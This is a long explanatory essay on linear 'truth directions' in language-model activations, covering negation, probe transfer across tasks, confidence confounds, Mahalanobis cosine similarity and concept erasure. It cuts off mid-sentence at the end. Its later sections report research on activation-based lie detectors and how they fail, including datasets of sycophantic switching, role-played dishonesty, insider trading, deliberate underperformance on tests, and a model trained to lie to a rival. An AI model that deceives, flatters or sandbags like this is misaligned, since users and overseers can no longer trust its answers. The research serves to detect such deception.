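Why did a truth direction from affirmative sentences fail so badly on negated ones? In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. One direction separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of sentence, and another separates them in opposite ways. Their model of an activation is

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

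Here μ is the average activation for sentences of the same topic and form, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is t_G, and the polarity-sensitive truth direction is t_P.

For an example in two dimensions, let μ be zero, t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3). A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative sentences below would have weights in the direction (2, 3). A general probe would have weights (1, 0), using only the first dimension.

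| Sentence | τ | p | Activation | Score, affirmative probe | Score, general probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | 1 | 1 | (2, 3) | 13 | 2 |
| Berlin is the capital of France | −1 | 1 | (−2, −3) | −13 | −2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 | 2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 5 | −2 |

The affirmative probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly but misclassifies both negated ones, while the general probe classifies all four correctly. Researchers can find the general truth direction, t_G, by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The truth direction is t_G + t_P for affirmative sentences and t_G − t_P for negated ones, so t_P cancels in the average.

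The formula also predicts when the failure will happen. Multiplying the two directions gives

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, as in the example, the affirmative probe labels true negations false and false negations true. If the two have the same length, it does no better than chance on negations. If t_P is shorter, say (0, 1), it labels them correctly.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reproduced the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction derived from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated sentences. Vicidomini also looked for the largest difference between true and false sentences in a mix of affirmative and negated ones, without labelling which sentences were negated. The result was almost exactly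 t_P, the direction that flips with negation. Searching for the most prominent difference may therefore find t_P even when a general direction exists.

The balance between the two directions changes across a model's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 9%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant and t_P's share shrank. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negations in early layers but transferred well in later ones.

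Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The truth directions for sentences about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage rather than a lasting feature of how models represent truth. This supports the case for a single direction, since a probe at a later layer may need only one. It also means the number of truth directions researchers find can depend on which layer they probe.

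### From true sentences to lies

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from their analysis and trained it only on short labelled statements. In a July 2024 summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. The harder test used 52 scenarios in which Llama-3-8B itself gave a true or false answer after some background text. The detector was 95% accurate on these, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The group's conference slides give 93.8%.

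The slides call the structure "universal" because it appears in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Each model has its own t_G, and "universal" does not mean that the direction works for every subject. The result on the 52 scenarios was striking for a detector not trained on conversations, but the sample is so small that each scenario counts for almost two percentage points. In another abstract for the same paper, Bürger and colleagues report only 82% on real-world lies for a classifier based on the general direction, so the figure may depend a good deal on the detector's design.

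A commenter asked whether t_G was a basic feature of the model or a combination of narrower ones. For example, part of it might flip for sentences in French, just as t_P flips for negations, and a probe trained on English would fail on them. Bürger replied that they couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the text. The best evidence against it was that t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement, different punctuation and the real-world scenarios. Each success makes such a flip less likely, but mostly for text similar to what they tested.

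More recent work confirms that the method works on a larger model, but also shows that AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is. *Social Priors* (2026) found a general direction in Qwen3-32B that had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative sentences and within negated ones. The same direction, applied unchanged in 15 related models, had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 new statements. But when the cut-off was set to keep false positives to 1%, it caught only about half of the cases it should have. Allowing 5% raised this to 76%. A detector that checks millions of sentences, few of them lies, would need a strict cut-off.

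### More varied training and more capable models

Another way to avoid accidental features is to train on material so varied that few features other than truth predict the labels throughout. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained one probe on more than 40 datasets to separate a model's factually correct outputs from its incorrect ones. (The hyperplane is the boundary where a linear probe's score is zero.) They tested it on new examples from familiar datasets, on new domains and on new tasks. Training on more varied datasets improved performance in all three tests and mattered more than the number of examples.

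The gains on new tasks are the most informative because a joint probe that only added up unrelated signals would not produce them. They give Liu and colleagues some reason to favour the hypothesis of a universal hyperplane. But the gains could also arise because, with 40 datasets, a new task is more likely to resemble one the probe has already seen. The results would be equally consistent with truth having several directions, each shared by a family of tasks.

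Not every model has a truth direction consistent enough for this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared models and found stronger truth directions in more capable ones, especially when negation was involved. Marks and Tegmark found a similar trend within the LLaMA-2 family. In LLaMA-2-13B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in LLaMA-2-70B both separated along the same direction. If the trend continues, today's leading models should have more consistent truth directions than any of these. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because it requires access to the models' activations.

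*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also trained probes on simple statements and found that they transferred to logically more complex ones, to question answering, and to cases where the prompt contained the relevant information. According to Poulis and colleagues, the transfer was strong for the logical forms but weaker on MMLU and TriviaQA, two broad tests of knowledge. Such a probe could filter a model's answers so that users see only those it rates as true.

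Some of the weakness on harder questions may arise because the model does not know the answers, rather than because the truth direction changes. Vicidomini found that a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of sentences about common facts, such as capitals and currencies, but 0.792 on a set of more obscure facts. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of the obscure facts, so in many cases it may have had no information about their truth for a probe to detect.

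The experiments support a general truth direction for short, uncontroversial statements about facts the model has learned, whether affirmative or negated, and across many topics. Researchers have found it in models from several families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, though mostly in the middle or later layers and less consistently in the weaker models. This is considerable progress after the failures of 2023, but the evidence doesn't cover most of what people would want to check for honesty, including contested claims and long conversations.

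### When the lie comes earlier in a conversation

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short dialogues in which an assistant asserts the statement, and ran them through two 8-billion-parameter models. They wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so the "lies" were simply false statements.

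Probes trained on single statements transferred well to dialogues that ended with the true or false claim, but very poorly when a few lines of small talk followed the claim. The detector from Bürger and colleagues had the same problem. It could not have shown up in their 52 scenarios, because the true or false answer always came at the end.

The probe may have transferred poorly to longer dialogues because the researchers read the activation at the last token of the conversation. After some small talk, that activation may contain little about a claim several lines back. Adding a fixed phrase at the end, which asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies, greatly improved transfer to the longer dialogues but slightly reduced transfer between some of the short formats. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came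 from making every conversation end the same way. Applying the probe at the end of each sentence might be another solution.

Even the successful transfers relied on data that a deployed detector would lack. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had hundreds of examples of each format and topic, so they could subtract the average activation for each before applying the probe. This removes any overall shift between kinds of text. A detector applied to a single unfamiliar conversation has no such average to subtract, so its cut-off could be wrong.

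## Evidence that truth directions change with the task

The probes that transferred best between topics used short statements written by researchers. Probes trained to distinguish a model's own right answers from its wrong ones have transferred less well. Papers often describe both kinds of experiment as a search for "truthfulness", but the experiments may measure different things.

### Probes for a model's own answers

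Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, recorded the activations of four models as they answered questions from ten datasets, which included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences with a pronoun to resolve. They trained a separate probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right. The probes worked best on activations from the tokens that gave the answer itself, such as a name or a number.

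Many of the probes also scored above chance on datasets they had not been trained on. But most of this apparent transfer vanished when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score of a simpler method, which predicts a model's errors from the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. The probes still transferred between some tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that the encoding of truthfulness is "not universal but rather multifaceted".

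In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared the directions themselves to find out why transfer fails. They used three models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA mostly test general knowledge, SQuAD asks about a given passage, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems and GSM8K contains harder ones. Another language model judged whether each answer was right, and they trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict this verdict from the activation at the end of the answer.

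The general-knowledge probes worked on one another's datasets, but the biology and arithmetic probes each worked only on their own. The cosine similarity between the TriviaQA and NQ probes was above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Pairs with more similar weights also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues treat the difference in direction as the cause of the failures, but weight similarity accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

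"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in the main model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Plain cosine similarity can also mislead, because it ignores how much the activations vary along each dimension.

Another test compared the dimensions used by sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero. These probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and most pairs had less than 15% overlap in the dimensions they used. Two probes with little overlap could still read the same signal, because when several dimensions carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small accidents in the data may decide which.

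The more informative tests used several datasets at once. A probe trained on six datasets always did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then tried to build a probe for the seventh dataset by mixing the weights of the other six probes:

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

They chose the amounts α₁ to α₆ using labelled examples from the seventh dataset, which a real detector would not have. The resulting probe still performed worse than the best direction for the seventh task, so that direction must contain something that the other six lack.

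However, the seventh task may still share a truth signal with the others. In the overlapping model from the four-dimensional example, every domain uses the first dimension and one of its own. The best mixture of the directions for A and B has an AUROC of 0.66 on C, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on C. The rebuilding test would therefore fail there too, even though all three domains share a truth signal in the first dimension.

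A probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the seven separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding the seven probes' weights together. Azizian and colleagues took this as confirmation that the directions are orthogonal, since overlapping directions should interfere. But overlapping directions interfere only if they partly oppose each other. In the four-dimensional example, adding the directions for A and B works almost equally well whether they overlap or not.

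Azizian and colleagues trained a more complicated probe, made of sixteen small neural networks and a component that learned which of them to rely on for each activation. On unfamiliar tasks, it only matched a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe that would accept at most 30% of a model's wrong answers on a new task. With an ordinary cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the cut-off much more cautiously reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

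### Directions from multiple-choice answers

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used answers from multiple-choice tests instead of the model's own. They placed each option after its question and recorded the activation at the end. The correctness direction was the average difference between the activations for right and wrong options, usually over 50 questions. They found one direction for ARC-Challenge, a school science test, one for the biology questions in MMLU, and one for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

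In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.311, and most pairs were below 0.17. Model size had no consistent effect. The directions were most separate in the larger Llama model, where no pair was above 0.10, while the highest value came from the larger Qwen model. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models have several independent notions of a correct answer.

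Armstrong and colleagues' own transfer results make this hard to accept for science and biology. In the smaller Qwen model and in Gemma, the science direction raised accuracy on biology questions by about 20 percentage points, compared with choosing the option the model found most probable. The biology direction left accuracy unchanged in Qwen and raised it by 8 points in Gemma. They suggest that the biology direction was poor because MMLU supplied only 10 to 30 examples per subject, some of them borderline.

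Such a noisy estimate also makes the cosine too low. If two estimated directions are each the sum of the same true direction and unrelated noise of equal length, their cosine will be about 0.5 rather than 1. The low cosines between science and biology are therefore weak evidence that the model represents correctness differently in the two subjects.

TruthfulQA provides better evidence that truth directions differ between tasks. In the three smallest models, TruthfulQA's own direction raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points, while the science direction raised it by only 5 to 13. But many of the right answers in TruthfulQA deny or qualify a popular belief, so its direction may partly reflect cautious wording. The science direction also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag by 11 to 27 points, but this drop isn't evidence about truth, because HellaSwag asks for the most natural ending to a passage and an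 unnatural ending need not be false.

### A true statement or a right answer?

Poulis and colleagues distinguish studies of whether a statement given to the model is true from studies of whether the model's own output is correct. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whichever model reads it, but the correctness of a model's answer depends on what the model writes, which is usually the best answer it has.

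This difference matters for honesty. If a model's settled answer is "Sydney", then it believes that wrong answer, in the modest sense of "belief" used here. A probe that detected only what the model believes would mark "Sydney" as true, just as it would mark "Canberra" as true for a model that had settled on the right answer, so it could not separate right answers from honest mistakes. A probe that does separate them must be using something else, most obviously the model's confidence.

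Orgad and colleagues found exceptions, in which a model's activations favoured the right answer although the model consistently wrote a wrong one. In those cases, a probe might detect a belief that the output didn't express. But in most experiments on models' own answers, nobody has separated these cases from those in which the model simply didn't know the answer.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) show how well confidence alone can predict whether a model's answer will be right. They trained a linear probe to make this prediction on TriviaQA, using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Across six models, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia, 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums. When a model went on to answer "I don't know", the activation usually lay even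 further towards the "wrong" end than it did for wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects confidence, and it can hardly reflect the truth of an answer that doesn't exist yet.

The same probe failed on GSM8K, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. They describe this as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness, but the probe's success on simple sums suggests that the split is between one-step and multi-step problems. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations contained some information about correctness, perhaps about how many steps a problem needed.

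Signs of difficulty vary by task. A hard trivia question may mention an obscure person, while a hard arithmetic problem may be long. Probes trained to predict errors could learn a different sign of difficulty for each dataset even if the model represented truth the same way in all of them. This could explain much of the separation that Azizian and colleagues found.

There is good evidence that such signs are useful. In five of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, a classifier that saw only the text of the question predicted success on trivia better than the probe. The classifier usually did worse than the probe on other datasets, so the activations also contained something more general. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that the length of a model's reasoning and the form of its answer also predict whether the answer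 is right.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an even simpler example, a test that mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe may succeed on such a test by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only such features of the question, and counting only the probe's improvement over that classifier as evidence about the model.

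Comparing right and wrong answers to the *same* question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for models' reasoning. When all the questions were pooled, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a prediction based on difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so they carried information beyond difficulty. The comparison of truth directions across tasks is worth repeating in this way, because any separation that remained could not come from signs of a hard question.

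Other work suggests that uncertainty transfers better than truth directions do. *TriLens* (2026) describes a detector that measures, at each layer, how spread out the model's next-word prediction is. On benchmarks it had not trained on, its average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.678 for a more standard activation probe. Confidence may not have a single direction either. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found a probe for accuracy to be nearly at right angles to the direction behind the confidence a model expresses in words.

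### Does the topic get in the way?

Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions. Most tasks formed their own clusters, and the differences between right and wrong answers were small compared with those between clusters. They think this is probably why their probes failed to transfer. The result is also open to the objection Quine and Sainsbury raised against pluralists, that truth stays the same across different subjects.

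Clusters alone can't explain a low AUROC for a linear probe, though, because shifting all of a domain's activations equally doesn't change how the probe ranks that domain's answers. Such a shift can make the cut-off badly wrong, which would help explain why the probes accepted so many wrong answers on some tasks. For the ranking to get worse, something must also change within the clusters, such as the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones or the amount of unrelated variation along the probe's direction.

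Clusters can do more harm when researchers train a probe on several tasks at once. Suppose a model gets most simple sums right and most biology questions wrong. A probe trained on both could do well in training by giving high scores to anything that looks like a sum, which would not help within biology or on a new subject.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove the topic. They recorded one activation at the end of the question, h_Q, and another at the end of the answer, h_A, and subtracted the part of the answer's activation that lies along the question's:

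v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / |h_Q|²) h_Q

For example, if h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 4), then v is (0, 4). Small neural networks were trained on v using general-knowledge questions and tested on biology. Adding the same vector to every example can change how a neural network ranks them, but not how a linear probe does, so removing differences between topics could help the network more.

Across four models, the AUROC on biology was 0.72 to 0.78, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for a standard probe. For Qwen3-14B, it was 0.77 without any training on biology and 0.78 with it. At least for this pair of subjects, a probe can fail to transfer mostly because of a flaw in its design.

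Removing the topic accounted for only part of the improvement. Yao and colleagues also chose layers and dimensions more carefully. Without the subtraction, those choices gave 0.66 from the answer's activation in Qwen3-14B. A probe that read only the question scored higher, at 0.71, so part of what transfers from trivia to biology may again be question difficulty. Yao and colleagues did not test mathematics, where Azizian and colleagues found some of the clearest separation.

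### Layers, counting and prompts

Poulis and colleagues gave models ready-made statements to read, which avoided the problem of confidence in a model's own answers. The simplest statements, taken from Marks and Tegmark, placed a city in a country, negated such a claim or joined two of them. Harder ones required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Poulis and colleagues also used equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations. They trained a probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

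In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but probes could read the truth of equations and of claims about longer lists only in much later layers. The reversal on negated facts lasted from layer 4 to layer 10. Someone who looked only at layer 7 would therefore conclude that affirmative and negated facts have opposite truth directions, although one direction works for both by the middle of the model.

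The arithmetic results show that testing a single layer can be misleading. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on new equations. At layer 25, a probe trained on the same equations averaged 0.96 on the simple, negated and paired statements about cities. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has unrelated truth signals for arithmetic and geography. Azizian and colleagues tested only the last layer and one three-quarters of the way through, so they could have missed agreement at other layers, although their use of the models' own answers may matter more.

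Poulis and colleagues did find that truth directions differed in counting tasks. A probe trained on claims about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city claims reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained a signal that the first probe missed. The difficulty began with lists of three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country, but with three it may need to keep a count.

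Probes failed differently on equations with three operations. Even a probe trained on these equations reached an AUROC of only 0.59 under one prompt, so there was little linear signal for any other probe to detect. The models probably had not worked out the answers while reading, and they could not write down intermediate steps. Longer calculations also require longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the results.

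Truth directions also changed with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the original ones. Different wordings of the request to assess a statement produced very similar directions. These requests also improved transfer. Probes trained on one-operation equations reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the simpler statements about cities, and those trained on two-operation equations reached 0.96.

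Some of the change came from the format. Putting a random sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after the statement also changed the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer in the same way. Including the question without "Answer:" left the directions close to the original ones. The improvement in transfer seems to need both a request to assess the statement and a cue to respond, perhaps because the model then has to prepare the same kind of verdict for statements about sums as for statements about cities.

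### From many directions to many truths

Pluralists usually divide truths by subject, such as physics, morality, law and comedy. If the separate directions reflected different ways of being true, they should follow similar divisions, but the experiments found different divisions. A probe trained on simple equations also works on claims about a different subject, where cities are. Yet a probe trained on claims about where two cities are fails when there are five, even though the subject is the same.

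Sher's version of pluralism doesn't fit the results any better. She allows logical words to affect the way a sentence is true, and "exactly two" is a logical expression. But probes for simple facts still work on "exactly two" claims about two cities and fail on "exactly two" claims about five, which require the model to do more counting.

The effect of the prompt is even harder to explain as a difference in truth, because asking whether a sentence is correct doesn't change the way in which it is true. When the model simply read "The city of Paris is in France", the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found when someone asked whether the sentence was correct.

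Separate directions could still mean that models represent truth internally in several ways, whatever truth itself is like. The counting results are the best evidence for this, because the statements were fixed and the other probe missed a signal that was present. But poor transfer between two tasks doesn't rule out a shared direction. Ying and colleagues found that joint training can recover a general direction where transfer between pairs of tasks fails.

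## Evidence that shared and separate directions coexist

Ying and colleagues' truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that a model has both general and specific truth directions. If so, the researchers whose probes transferred to other domains and those whose probes didn't could both be right. The spectrum runs from a direction that separates true from false in every domain, through directions that several domains share, to directions that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of these, so its failure elsewhere doesn't show that the model lacks a general direction.

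The hypothesis as stated rules out very little, since only a model whose directions were all general or all specific would contradict it. The experiments are more informative because they show which domains share directions and give some evidence about whether the general direction is a real feature of the model.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds:

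- definitional ("a triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("99 < 100")
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
- ethical, where the model reads a description of an action followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong"

These kinds match the divisions that pluralists draw more closely than the tasks in most earlier experiments did. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. For the other four kinds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made them false by adding "not", changing a number or swapping in wrong information, such as giving Captain America's real name as Tony Stark. This gave about 1,200 statements of each kind.

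They built another set from sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users the answers they want. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented expert's biography and preferred answer added. They kept the cases in which the model switched from its own answer to the expert's, and paired each with a control in which the same expert endorsed the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. The main model, Llama-3.3-70B, switched only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident.

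For the "expectation-inverted" set, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this instruction with ordinary true and false statements. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the *true* statements as lies. These statements are not lies in the sense used here, because the model does not have to believe they are false. Three older sets gave the model a reason to deceive, in scenarios involving insider trading, role-play, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

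### What transferred

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. The probes transferred less consistently to the three older deception sets.

Some of the transfer among the five kinds may come from how Ying and colleagues made the statements. Gemini produced the false versions of four kinds by rewriting true ones, which could leave similar traces in all four, such as more uses of "not". Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and probe type that transferred best among the five kinds. The ethical statements are the best evidence here because they came from a different source, and because either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" can be correct, depending on the action.

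Probes trained on the five kinds had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on sycophantic lying had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds. But a joint probe trained on every domain did about as well on each domain as the best probe for it.

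The reversed labels help explain the 0.28. If the model's activations still marked literal truth while it played a dishonest person, a probe trained on those labels would learn to give true statements low scores, and its AUROC on ordinary statements would be close to 0. A probe that learned to detect whether a statement was what the user wanted would have an AUROC close to 1, because the prompt for most of the ordinary statements asks for a fact. The actual AUROC was closer to 0, so the probe probably relied partly on literal truth. The 0.55 in the opposite direction could likewise come from two signals that cancel rather than from no signal.

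In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this ambiguity with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true number always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. The two are always opposite with rivals, so the probe's AUROC for the true number and its AUROC for the called-for answer must add up to 1 in those conversations.

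Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing well until it lied to the rival in every test. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number when the model spoke to rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the answer the game called for. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true number, so the information was still there. But that probe may have found only a copy of the number given in the prompt, rather than anything like a judgement of truth.

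The joint probe that Ying and colleagues trained has a related problem. To succeed on every set, it has to give true statements high scores in ordinary conversation and low scores when the model is playing a dishonest person, so it can't simply be detecting literal truth.

### A better way to compare directions

Azizian and colleagues inferred from low cosine similarities that truth directions differ between tasks. Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure, because it counts every dimension equally even though activations hardly vary along most of them. They use Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

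similarity = w_A·Σw_B / (√(w_A·Σw_A) √(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the domain on which the probes are tested. Covariance records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the scores that the two probes assign to the same activations. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are uncorrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

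Suppose activations have two dimensions that vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second.

| Weights of the two probes | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.83 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 0.98 | 0 |

The probes in the top row have weights that point in nearly opposite directions, but they rank most statements alike because the first dimension varies so much that it largely determines both scores. In the bottom row, the weights are almost parallel but the scores are uncorrelated. This is because each dimension contributes equally to the variation in a score, and the probes' weights have the same sign on the second dimension but opposite signs on the first.

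Real activations are even more uneven. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Most of a probe's weights therefore have little effect on its scores, but they all count towards the ordinary cosine. A linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

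*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, June 2026) extended the test to three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of them unrelated to truth. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition for the Mahalanobis cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine. The low ordinary cosines that Armstrong and colleagues reported in October 2026 are therefore weak evidence that models represent correctness differently in different tasks.

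The follow-up also proves why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the separation between true and false statements in the new domain, measured in units of the noise, as in the four-dimensional example. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is again Φ(s / √2). If the two classes are also the same size and the new domain's own probe separates its statements very well, then approximately

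similarity = s / √(4 + s²)

The AUROC and the similarity both rise quickly at first and then level off in much the same way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, roughly AUROC = 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity. When s is 1, for instance, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. An AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a similarity of about −0.39.

This proof makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. A domain's own probe ranks its statements almost perfectly, so another probe with highly correlated scores will usually rank them well too. The Mahalanobis cosine is a good measure of how closely two probes agree, but it doesn't explain why a model's truth directions agree in some domains and not in others.

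It also can't predict whether a probe will work on claims about the minimum wage, because computing it requires another probe trained on labelled examples from that domain. In the follow-up, Ying and colleagues suggest that CCS, which needs no labels, could supply that probe, but this would be risky because CCS has sometimes detected the word "not" instead of truth. The straight-line relationship is also weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79.

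### Removing directions one by one

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues found a direction, removed it from the activations and looked for another. They began by training a joint probe on all the domains and scaling its weights to length 1. Calling the result u, they replaced every activation h with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The original probe then gave every activation the same score, because nothing was left along its direction. They trained a new joint probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until they had five general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading.

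They then did the same with smaller groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to remove the directions shared within each group. In total, they removed between 14 and 22 shared directions (the paper gives different counts in different places). Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

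The five general directions may reflect fewer than five general signals of truth, because a probe can find the same signal again after an earlier probe's direction has been removed. Suppose a probe's weights are the sum of the real truth direction and unrelated noise of equal length at right angles to it. Removing the probe's direction leaves about 71% of the distance between the average true and false activations, which the next probe can use. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is not ideal for erasing information, but they used it because it produces a series of separate directions that they can test.

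The specific directions may also reflect quirks in how each domain's dataset was written. Removing everything the domains share leaves any such quirks, along with the ways the model represents truth in only one domain. Ying and colleagues warn that statements written by a language model may contain such quirks. Testing each specific direction on a second, independently written dataset from the same domain would help distinguish these quirks from domain-specific representations of truth.

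### Erasing one kind of truth

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a more thorough method. It changes the activations as little as possible while making the average activation for true statements in a chosen domain equal to the average for false ones. No linear probe can then do better than chance in that domain.

Suppose that definitional, empirical and ethical truths share one direction, and that definitional and empirical truths also share a second. Erasing ethical truth should largely remove the direction common to all three. A new probe trained on definitions would then have to rely on the second direction, so it would still work on empirical claims. If the only direction left for definitional truth were unique to it, the new probe would work on definitions but fail on empirical claims. Testing where the new probe works can therefore show which domains share a direction.

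Ying and colleagues erased the five kinds of truth one at a time and retrained the probes after each erasure. AUROC fell to about 0.5 in the erased domain, while probes for the other domains still worked almost perfectly on new examples from their own domain. But transfer between domains became uneven, and a probe might still work in some domains and fail completely in others, depending on which kind of truth was erased and which it had trained on.

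This is good evidence that the model uses more than a single direction for the five kinds. A single direction would explain why they all transferred to one another before erasure, but erasing it through one domain should then have ruined the others as well.

Ying and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of shared and separate directions that could explain the results. Their best fit consisted mostly of directions shared by three to six domains, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. The method somewhat favours shared directions because it counts each direction once, however many domains share it. It also uses only probes trained on single domains, so it could miss a general direction that can be found only by training on several domains together.

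### Do the directions affect answers?

In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions influence what the model writes. They added each direction to the model's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable it found the right answer than a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The effect of a direction was the change in

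log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

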